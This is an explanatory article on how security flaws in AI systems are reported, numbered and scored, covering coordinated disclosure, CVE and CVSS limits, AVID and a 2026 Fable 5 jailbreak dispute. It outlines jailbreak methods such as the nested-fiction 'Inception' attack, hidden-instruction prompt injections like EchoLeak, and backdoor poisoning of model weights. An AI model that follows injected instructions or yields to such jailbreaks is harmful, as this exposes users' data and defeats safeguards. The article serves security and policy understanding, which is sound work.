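# Cross-border and public-private reporting of security flaws in AI systems

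## What an AI security flaw is and how software flaws are reported

AI flaw reporting means disclosing a weakness in an AI system to the people who can act on it. They may work for the company that built the system, rival companies whose systems have the same weakness, or cybersecurity agencies in several countries. Software makers and security researchers have had procedures for reporting software flaws since the late 1980s, and most AI procedures borrow from them, though they suit AI imperfectly. AI companies, officials and researchers still disagree over what counts as a flaw, how serious a given flaw is and who should hear about it first.

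A case from June 2026 involved all three disagreements. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills and safeguards to keep the public from using those skills. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, found a way round the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about other companies' leading models. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it could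 comply only by switching off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model, for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Within four days, a finding by one company's researchers had come to involve a second company and several US departments. If Jassy was right about their models, Anthropic's competitors also had good reason to want the details. So did the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

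### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest term in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to break a system's security, whether or not anyone has. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened.

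A pharmacy's chatbot has a flaw if it gives worse advice in Welsh than in English, even though no attacker is involved. If a stranger could persuade it to reveal customers' prescriptions, that flaw is also a vulnerability. Once a stranger does so, the pharmacy has an incident.

Security staff often apply a stricter test. The programme behind CVE, the international list of publicly known software vulnerabilities, requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). Much bad AI behaviour does not meet that test, so they too proposed "flaw" as a separate term. But they defined it as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Whether something counts as a flaw then depends on the developer's own documentation, which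 is why they also want fuller documentation and an independent panel to settle disputes. This seems awkward when one weakness turns up in eight companies' products, since each company will have written a different scope. Longpre and colleagues' definition, which includes implicit policies, is vaguer but easier to apply across companies.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary bugs

People use "AI vulnerability" for at least three kinds of problem. All of them appear in the early 2025 notes of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US-funded team at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between people who find flaws and companies that can fix them.

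A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two. In the first, named "Inception" by its finder, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, and then a second scenario inside it where the usual rules do not hold. In the second, the user asks the model how it should not reply to a request, and then switches back and forth between ordinary questions and forbidden ones. With almost identical wording, Inception worked on services from eight companies and the second jailbreak worked on services from seven. Both are therefore transferable flaws, meaning flaws found in one AI system that also work on others. By contrast, the jailbreak in the CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and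 search functions* (2025) concerned a single OpenAI product and relied on questions about a particular period of history.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Anthropic uses the term "universal jailbreak" only for a method that gets past a model's safeguards very broadly, and it classed the method behind the June 2026 order as narrow. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models would do without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. It also said it doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, fixing a jailbreak mostly means making it rarer, narrower or harder to carry out.

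Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, a prompt injection often targets the user. The attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. For instance, an assistant that sorts someone's email might open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. An attacker who can reach the prompt directly doesn't need to hide the instructions. In February 2025 the CERT Coordination Center listed a flaw of this kind in PandasAI, a tool that lets people question their data in plain language. An attacker could use the tool's interactive prompt to make it run any Python code. A security engineer would recognise this as a vulnerability because it gives the attacker control of a machine.

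Some security flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs. In April 2025, CERT/CC listed several "deserialization" vulnerabilities in versions 2.4.0 and earlier of PyTorch Lightning, a software framework for training models. Deserialization means rebuilding a program's data from a saved file. If the program doesn't restrict what it accepts from the file, an attacker can put commands in it. The same mistake could occur in accounting software. Maintainers fix such bugs by changing the code and releasing a new version for users to install.

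These differences affect what companies do with a report. When CERT/CC sent the two jailbreaks to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the company replied that it considered the matter "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and CERT/CC staff recorded DeepSeek as not affected by Inception. DeepSeek's position was defensible under the CVE programme's definition, because it is hard to say which component loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability when a chatbot writes a phishing email. But the company was plainly affected under the broader definition of a flaw.

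### Flaws in AI and flaws that AI finds

AI models now find many flaws in ordinary software, and these are easily confused with flaws in the models themselves. The Fable 5 case involved both. The jailbreak was a flaw in an AI system. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the jailbroken model then identified a few minor vulnerabilities in other software, all already known.

*PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 that falls wholly in the second category, since PHP is a programming language for websites and has no AI in it. Moussouris likens the case to the flaw Dan Kaminsky discovered in the internet's address system in 2008, when many vendors had to prepare fixes in secret, and expects many more such disclosures as people use AI tools to audit the same foundational code. This matters for AI flaws mainly because the same coordinators and agencies handle reports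 of both kinds.

Some cases are harder to classify. In November 2026 Amazon said that hackers' AI agents had taken 11 minutes to find a zero-day (a flaw with no fix yet available) in MONAI Label, an AI-assisted tool for labelling medical images. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed the flaw and told federal agencies to patch it, according to *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). It counts as a flaw in AI because it was in an AI product, regardless of who or what found it.

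### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Most of the software industry handles vulnerabilities through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means privately telling those who can fix a flaw and giving them time to act before telling the public. The finder, who may be an academic, a paid tester, a rival company's engineer or a customer, confirms that the problem is repeatable and reports it to the vendor (the company or project responsible for the product). If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which contacts the vendors and manages the timing of disclosure.

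The vendor's staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the problem, deciding whether it is real, judging how serious it is and working out which products have it. If they accept the report, they build and test a fix. Meanwhile everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. Embargoes run from a few days to many months. Kaminsky's lasted about five months, and the one for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors, lasted about seven. An embargo is harder to keep with several vendors, because the first to release a fix shows attackers where to look in the others' products. Before publication someone assigns an identifier, usually a CVE number, so that all parties know they are discussing the same flaw. Then the vendor publishes the fix with an advisory, and the coordinator may also publish a note. Users remain exposed until they install the update.

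Many countries also have a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Its staff receive reports, warn the operators of important systems such as hospitals and power grids, and keep in touch with their counterparts abroad.

The two jailbreaks of 2025 went through roughly this process. David Kuzsmar reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. CERT Coordination Center staff notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, the company behind the chatbot Grok, on 8 April. They published a note on the jailbreaks on 25 April, 50 days after notifying most of the companies and 17 days after notifying X. The note includes a general remark that various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but the only statement in it is DeepSeek's. The other six companies have the status "unknown", and Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot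 is on the list of affected services. A hospital or bank that used one of these chatbots could not have learned from the note whether its supplier had fixed anything.

The steps suit AI models poorly, partly because they assume a product either has the flaw or doesn't. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a machine-learning model to make mistakes, so one bad output proves little. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless to the vendor, while a simple method for getting any email past the filter is valuable. Triage for a model is therefore partly a statistical judgement. The fix may involve retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for, all of which take more work than correcting a line of code. Most consumer models also run on the developer's own servers, with no version number that users can see, so once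 the developer has changed something, outsiders cannot reproduce the problem and must rely on the developer's account.

### The quarrel over full disclosure

CERT/CC dates from November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. In response, the US defence research agency DARPA had Carnegie Mellon set up a permanent team, the first of its kind, to coordinate the handling of such incidents. Staff took reports in confidence and worked on them privately with vendors. The weakness of this approach is that a vendor told about a flaw in private has little reason to fix it quickly.

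Supporters of full disclosure wanted finders to publish everything as early as possible. They argued that customers cannot demand a fix for a flaw they have never heard of, and that administrators cannot judge risks that vendors hide from them. The security writer Bruce Schneier defended this view in 2007, arguing that only public scrutiny reliably improves security. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked the practice as "information anarchy". His side argued that most users cannot act on the details of a flaw until the vendor supplies a fix, but even unskilled attackers can exploit them. It called its own approach "responsible disclosure", which implied that other approaches were irresponsible. Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated" instead.

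Whether to publish a flaw or keep it secret depends largely on whether anyone else already knows about it, which the finder usually can't tell. If nobody else knows, secrecy does little harm and publication helps attackers, but if criminals found the flaw months ago, secrecy mainly keeps the victims ignorant. Publication deadlines became the usual compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days before it publishes, and a common rule cuts the period to seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. CERT/CC typically publishes after 45 days if a vendor refuses to act or cannot be reached. In 2013 and 2014, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission turned the practice into two standards. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how a vendor investigates and fixes a flaw internally,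 and ISO/IEC 29147 covers how it receives reports and publishes advisories.

The old arguments about disclosure apply differently to AI flaws. A jailbreak can be a paragraph of plain English that takes no special tools to write, so its finder has less reason to assume that nobody else has it, which favours early publication. But full disclosure was also meant to let users defend themselves, and someone who chats with a model on a company's server has nothing to patch, though a business that builds on the model can add its own filters. Many finders don't weigh these arguments at all. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks are simply posted on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and blame this partly on how hard it is to find out where to report them.

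### Between companies and governments, and between countries

Coordinated disclosure developed mostly between private finders and vendors. Reports about a widely used AI model also have to pass between companies and governments, and between countries. In both cases, the sender gives up control of dangerous information.

A developer knows its own model best, while officials may know who is attacking and which hospitals or banks to warn, so each has information the other could use. But a company that describes a flaw to officials gives evidence to people who can penalise it or its business partners, and officials who warn a company have to trust it to act quickly and keep quiet. In June 2026, this exchange went badly between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic complained that the export control order came without specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.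 A source familiar with the company told Nolan that there had been no warning before a 90-minute deadline. A senior official instead said that the company's reckless handling of the concerns had damaged the government's trust, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). About 100 cybersecurity leaders opposed the order because it took a useful tool away from defenders, according to Stan (2026) in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. Whichever account is right, the next company that finds a flaw in a partner's model will probably hesitate more before telling officials.

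Part of the argument was about severity, which the parties have begun to address. When the models returned, Anthropic said it was developing a shared standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) described the plan as a common severity score and a shared playbook for responding. Anthropic also promised federal authorities access to its frontier models before release.

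Reporting a flaw across a border requires a different kind of trust. In March 2025 a coordinator funded by the US government wrote to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France about jailbreaks that also worked on American products. Until the other affected companies have fixed their systems, the recipient of such a notice could use it to attack them, and so could any government that can obtain it from the recipient. But leaving foreign companies out leaves their users exposed, including some in the coordinator's own country. AI companies also employ foreign nationals. The June 2026 order applied to those at Anthropic, so some of the company's employees lost access to the model whose flaw the government wanted fixed.

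## How AI flaws are classified, numbered and catalogued

A company in one country and a government agency in another can work on the same flaw only if both know which flaw they are talking about. For ordinary software, they can usually identify it using the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which began in 1999. Until then, makers of security tools each had their own names for the same weaknesses, and comparing two tools' results took a lot of work, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024). MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs the list with government money.

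Few CVE entries concern AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% related to AI, and two thirds of those were conventional bugs in the software that AI products depend on. Attacks on AI itself made up 0.52% of all entries, or fewer than 700. That count is uncertain, because mislabelling one ordinary entry in 200 would produce about as many false positives.

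### How a flaw gets a number

In 2024, 412 organisations could assign CVE numbers. These "numbering authorities" include software makers, open-source projects, national CSIRTs and coordinators. Each has a defined scope, often its own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the authority with the most fitting scope, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number.

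If a flaw is public and the maker declines to number it or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a root must decide whether it is a vulnerability, and can have another authority number it. If the flaw is still secret and the maker decides that it is not a vulnerability, the finder has to start a dispute. An AI developer that is a numbering authority therefore has the first say over whether its own model's behaviour counts as a vulnerability, and a finder who has kept the flaw secret is in a weaker position than one who has published it.

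A CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and link to a public source other than the record itself. It should also list the fixed versions, but it need not include a severity score. For the type, authorities normally pick a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Prompt injection has had its own class since 2024. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted it, according to the history in *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

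CWE classes describe what went wrong in the software but often miss the model's role. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examines 295 security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub that mention language models. The researchers labelled 100 of them by hand using the top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a security non-profit, and concluded that neither CWE nor the OWASP list is enough alone.

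The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD staff "enrich" CVE records by adding a severity score, a CWE class and a standard name for each affected product. A hospital's scanning software can then use the standard names to check the programs on its machines against the database and raise an alert if any match.

### Can a model's behaviour be a vulnerability?

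NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models and the software for running them, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVEs should almost never be assigned to models. Its reasoning is that a model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until other software loads it and passes it queries. If an attacker extracts something from the model, the mistake probably lies in that other software, whose makers gave the wrong people access or failed to check the model's output. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into, say, a web form. The database carries out the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on.

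NVIDIA proposes two tests for whether a flaw in an AI model should get its own number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. In NVIDIA's view, jailbreaks, theft of a model by repeated querying and leaks of training data fail these tests because any model with unrestricted access is open to them. NVIDIA makes an exception when someone has poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor, because the resulting file is a distinct object that users can look for and delete.

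The comparison with a database is weaker than it seems. Nobody expects a database to judge whether a command is proper, but developers train chat models to refuse certain requests and tell customers that they do, so a successful jailbreak defeats something the maker intended. Not all jailbreaks are universal, either. The one that relied on questions about a period of history concerned a single OpenAI product. NVIDIA also uses only the half of the CVE Program's definition that covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other half covers behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", which is close to Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw, except that theirs also includes safety policies. Whether a jailbreak meets the CVE definition therefore depends largely on whether a rule such as one against explaining nerve agents is a security policy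 or a safety policy, and the CVE Program leaves such questions to each numbering authority's judgement.

NVIDIA's argument about usefulness is more persuasive. People read CVE records to fix things, and a thousand entries that amount to "this model can be jailbroken" would give an administrator nothing to act on.

Some researchers conclude that AI needs its own system because AI flaws fit the CVE system badly. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, think that adapting existing schemes is "doomed to fail" and want an independent body to oversee AI security reporting. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose a separate database with "AI-CVE" numbers. Their sample record describes membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in a model's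 training set, and rates it 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA does not consider the same attack a model vulnerability. Their disagreement about this attack is more about the label than about what engineers should do, since both recommend differential privacy (adding noise so that no single person's record shows) and warn against services that return overly detailed outputs.

The CVE Program's position is now closer to NVIDIA's than to the reformers'. According to *No CVE No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, the program formed a working group on AI in August 2024, which soon distinguished between types of prompt injection. An injection that only gets past a detector should generally not get a CVE number, but one that exposes personal data or hidden functions can. In October 2025 the group showed the CVE Board a draft playbook and stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models,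 not in the models (CVE Board, 2025).

The August 2026 rules have no separate section on AI. A numbering authority must not assign or refuse a number solely because the technology is AI. It should not treat the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. It may assign a number to a product that someone has modified to be malicious, which seems to cover NVIDIA's poisoned weights. If it cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the problem.

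### Three cases under the current rules

A bug in an AI agent framework is easy to catalogue. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* mentions a path traversal vulnerability in DB-GPT, an open-source framework for building AI agents that work with data. Such a vulnerability lets an attacker request a file by a path that leads outside the program's permitted folder. DB-GPT has version numbers, CWE has a class for the mistake, and the maintainers can correct the code, so neither NVIDIA nor its critics would object to giving the flaw a CVE number.

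EchoLeak was a prompt injection in a hosted assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out a user's private data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw is numbered CVE-2025-32711, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) uses it as a worked example. Leaked data is a clear loss of confidentiality, so EchoLeak meets the working group's criterion. But Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, and customers had no version to look up and no update to install.

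The record of a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects that customers can run themselves, is more useful. The flaw let an attacker read the contents of a private issue (a discussion thread). The entry in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, part of a European database, lists the affected versions, which start at 16.0, and the releases that fix the flaw (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), so an administrator can quickly tell whether the company is exposed.

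A jailbreak of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is much harder to classify. Suppose a paragraph of text makes such a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. If the developer accepts that this is a vulnerability, numbering authorities should agree. Otherwise, the decision depends on the bypass rule. Training a model to refuse is inherently imperfect, so one jailbreak probably would not qualify. A method that defeats refusals nearly every time might qualify, because one could then call the training fundamentally ineffective. Two careful authorities could apply these rules to the same jailbreak and reach opposite answers. A number would also help less than usual, because the developer can publish new weights but cannot recall the copies people already have.

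Under CVE rules, a flaw gets one number across all products that share the vulnerable code, but should get separate numbers in products that don't. A flaw that transfers between AI systems with different code could therefore receive several numbers. Inception, the jailbreak that worked on services from eight companies in 2025, could receive as many as eight. Somebody would then have to keep a list of which numbers belonged together, which is the kind of work CVE was created to eliminate.

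### Why AI flaws are hard to record

Model outputs vary from run to run, which makes it hard even to confirm a report. If a jailbreak works on one try in twenty and the tries are independent, an engineer who tests it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report. An attacker who runs it sixty times from a script has a better than 95% chance of at least one success. A useful record would need to include the success rate and the number of trials, but CVE doesn't require either.

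McHugh complains that four years after prompt injection was discovered, people still mostly document attacks as verbatim strings. Many different wordings can lead a model to the same harmful action, so two records may describe one attack, and a filter built from the first may miss the second. He suggests labelling the parts of an attack instead, such as what carries the instructions, how the attacker hides them, what they make the system do and how the stolen data gets out.

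Flaws in hosted models, which developers can change on their own servers, are hard to catalogue. A numbering authority is not allowed to assign a number to a vulnerability that nobody has published or intends to publish. If a developer repairs a hosted model without telling anyone, the flaw is therefore never listed, and another company with the same flaw never learns of it. Even when a record exists, its version field may be almost useless. Fazelnia and colleagues' sample record for hosted services from Google and Amazon gives the version as "2017".

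Bieringer and colleagues point out that companies usually keep their AI models and training data confidential, so an outsider may be unable to verify a flaw. With a published program, by contrast, anyone can inspect the faulty part.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) met most of these difficulties early. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a presentation from its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. CERT/CC's later guide, *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, grew out of a 2014–15 study of internet-connected devices, and CERT/CC staff came to recognise the same problems in AI. They found that the opacity of AI systems hampers developers as well as outsiders, and that updating a product can be awkward when it depends on one particular model from another company.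 When they talked with AI developers, they could not always tell what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. Many new vendors were unprepared to receive reports and went through something like the stages of grief when one arrived.

The same guide warns that scanning tools look mainly for flaws already in the big databases, which focus heavily on traditional systems such as Windows and Linux. The guide predicted that this gap would last for some time, and Maugeri's figures suggest that it has.

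### Scoring severity

Security teams rank flaws largely by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the basic score combines two parts. One measures how easy the attack is, for instance whether it works over the internet and whether it needs an account or a victim's help. The other measures the damage. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the damage part is

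6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If all three are zero, the whole score is zero.

Under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a jailbreak that anyone can use over the internet without an account could get three different scores. It gets 0 if the scorer decides that producing a forbidden answer doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, 5.3 ("medium") if the scorer considers it a low loss of integrity, and 7.5 ("high") if a high loss. All three readings seem defensible. The score barely reflects how reliably the jailbreak works, because attack complexity can only be "low" or "high". Changing it to "high" lowers the 7.5 to 5.9, whether the jailbreak works one time in three or one time in three thousand.

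*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk study set in health care, found that CVSS 3.1 also has no native way to represent an attacker running up the victim's computing bill with floods of prompts, or agents calling one another in endless loops. The researchers had to approximate these attacks with the existing metrics, and quite different attacks received similar scores. Fazelnia and colleagues add that a fixed score suits a changing model poorly, and that bad decisions may do great harm without affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability. They suggest rescoring at intervals and adding new metrics, but concede that nobody yet knows how to measure these consistently.

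AI flaws that get CVE numbers tend to have high severity scores. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), 51.2% of vulnerabilities in which a language model was part of the attack had a critical rating, well above the share for conventional software. This may be due more to selection than to AI itself, because a prompt injection usually gets a number only if it leads to something like stolen data or control of a machine. The jailbreak severity standard that Anthropic said it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would cover some of what CVSS leaves out.

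### AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit, accepts much of what CVE rejects. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists 40 AVID vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023, and Bieringer and colleagues found 53 entries in a count updated to June 2025. AVID's operators have since relaunched it, narrowing its scope to general-purpose AI and the tools for building it, and added 277 reports at once. Some of these reports are jailbreak results from automated scanners, and others are copied from existing CVE records about AI software.

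AVID's staff also now label all new entries "reports" rather than "vulnerabilities" because, as Majumdar explains, the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Users can sort the reports by whichever classification they prefer, including CVSS scores. This is a sensible way to avoid the dispute over definitions, but it means that an AVID number certifies very little. The number also probably won't trigger an alert in a hospital's vulnerability scanner, since scanners rely on CVE and the large national databases.

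### Three national databases compared

Databases that use the same CVE numbers can still give different details for the same flaw. *A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 records from the US, Japanese and Chinese databases, covering December 2014 to January 2024. It matches records by CVE number, then compares severity scores, product names and dates. The data cover software in general and end before most of the AI cases described here, but AI flaws that enter these databases go through the same offices.

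| Database | Records | Share that match a US record | CVSS versions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD (United States) | 221,486 | – | several, including 3.1 |
| JVNDB (Japan) | 223,690 | 98.9% | 2.0 and 3.0 |
| CNVD (China) | 111,243 | 78.6% | 2.0 only |

For flaws listed in both the Chinese and US databases, the Chinese score was higher in 63.4% of cases, typically by 1.5 to 2 points. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether this came from deeper technical review or from editorial policy. The two databases named different vendors for 25.9% of shared flaws. Sometimes the US record named the distributor of a program and the Chinese record named its original developer. Such mismatches are likely to cause confusion when an AI product is built on another company's model, since a notice could easily go to the wrong firm.

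The Chinese database had 23,820 records with no US counterpart, so a US company relying on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) would not have seen them. Nearly three quarters of these records concerned regional software, such as Chinese website-building systems. China also has a separate database for AI flaws, which may widen the gap between the two countries' records.

The Chinese office processed reports the fastest after receiving them, but the US database usually published flaws that both listed some days earlier. Japan's database published flaws an average of 42 days before the US database in 2014–2019 and an average of 323 days after it since 2020, though the gap varied enormously between individual records.

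### Depending on one country

Only 447 of the Japanese records had no CVE number, so Japan's database would lose nearly its whole supply of new records if the CVE Program stopped. That almost happened in 2025. On 15 April, news broke that MITRE's contract with the US government would expire the following day. CISA, which funds the programme, extended the contract for 11 months just in time. In March 2026, as that extension ran out, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said CVE had full funding. Pete Allor, a member of the CVE Board, said it had moved from discretionary spending to CISA's core programmes. This makes a sudden lapse less likely, but one government still decides whether to fund the programme.

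The NVD's crisis has developed more slowly. After staff and funding cuts in 2024, 90% of new submissions went without enrichment. In April 2026 NIST announced that it would limit its work on CVE entries because submissions were surging. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that around the same time Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135 new CVEs for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025. He counted an average of 174 arriving each day, up from 132 in 2025. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026), participants described sharply heavier workloads.

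The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities during a six-month trial, mostly ones that their models find in other people's software. The companies must have humans validate the findings, and may not number flaws in products whose supplier is itself a numbering authority.

Without enrichment, a flaw's record has either no severity score or one from whoever issued its number, often the product's maker. To study recent trends, *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's ability to find vulnerabilities, had to use the issuer's score where there was one, then CISA's, then the NVD's. By these scores, the share of records rated high or critical rose from 38% in 2023 to 57% in July–October 2026, even with the set of issuers held fixed. The lack of expert scoring is a bigger problem for AI flaws than for most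 others, because the standard formula gives little guidance on how to score them. In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes meant to rebuild the whole CVE system.

Europe has two partial substitutes for CVE. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It gathers records from vendors, response teams and other databases, including CVE itself, and ENISA does not intend it as a replacement. GCVE, which began at CIRCL in Luxembourg, lets member organisations issue their own numbers without a central body, so numbering could continue if MITRE stopped. It has no scheme for AI flaws comparable to AVID's. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) sets out how to label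 a record that AI helped to write, whatever kind of product the flaw is in.

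## How a researcher reports a flaw to an AI developer

Someone who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards first has to work out whom to tell. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel suited which flaw. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC, which software security specialists are more likely to know.

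Some companies give researchers no public way to report a flaw. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, up to August 2025. Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no public reporting channel. About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays finders for valid reports, and 16% took reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address. Only 8% of companies that make AI models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science platforms.

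Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI in their policies. The earliest mention was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. If a company's policy doesn't mention AI, a researcher who gets its assistant to reveal another customer's data can still report an ordinary data leak, but one who finds a jailbreak has to guess whether the company accepts such reports.

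### Twelve reporting systems compared

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the non-profit MITRE run one each. The other five are the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, two public databases of AI incidents, and an OECD reporting framework that is not yet a public form. The team recorded which details each form collects and what its operator does with a report. The team also consulted 49 people at 32 organisations and had security researchers try an early version of its own form on flaws they had already found.

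Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Nine of the 12 offer a way to make a report public, and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. The forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's.

These counts describe stated policy more than practice. Three of the four developer systems are among the eight with a coordination process, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. Some details are also out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their programmes since the team checked the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. The team was also designing its own form, so it had some incentive to find fault with the existing ones.

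The survey identifies five problems, the first of which is that reporting systems are hard to find and understand. Finders often can't tell in advance whether they can stay anonymous, whether they may publish, or who else will see the report.

The next problem is that reporting systems differ in scope. Some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, while both of OpenAI's systems may cover the same flaw. Each operator sorts flaws and harms into its own categories, which are hard to match to those of other operators.

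Forms also tend to miss the details that engineers need. Developers told the team that they want to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Users can reach Anthropic's Claude, for instance, on a website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. But finders wanted short forms and warned that long ones would put people off. Academics added that outsiders often cannot know what caused a flaw, because they cannot see the training data or the developer's hidden instructions.

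Poor coordination is the fourth problem. A finder whose flaw works on several companies' models has to fill in a form for each, and if the finder tells only one company, that company may keep the report from its rivals for competitive reasons. People who receive reports also said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for this information. Longpre and colleagues' tool is meant to send one report to many recipients.

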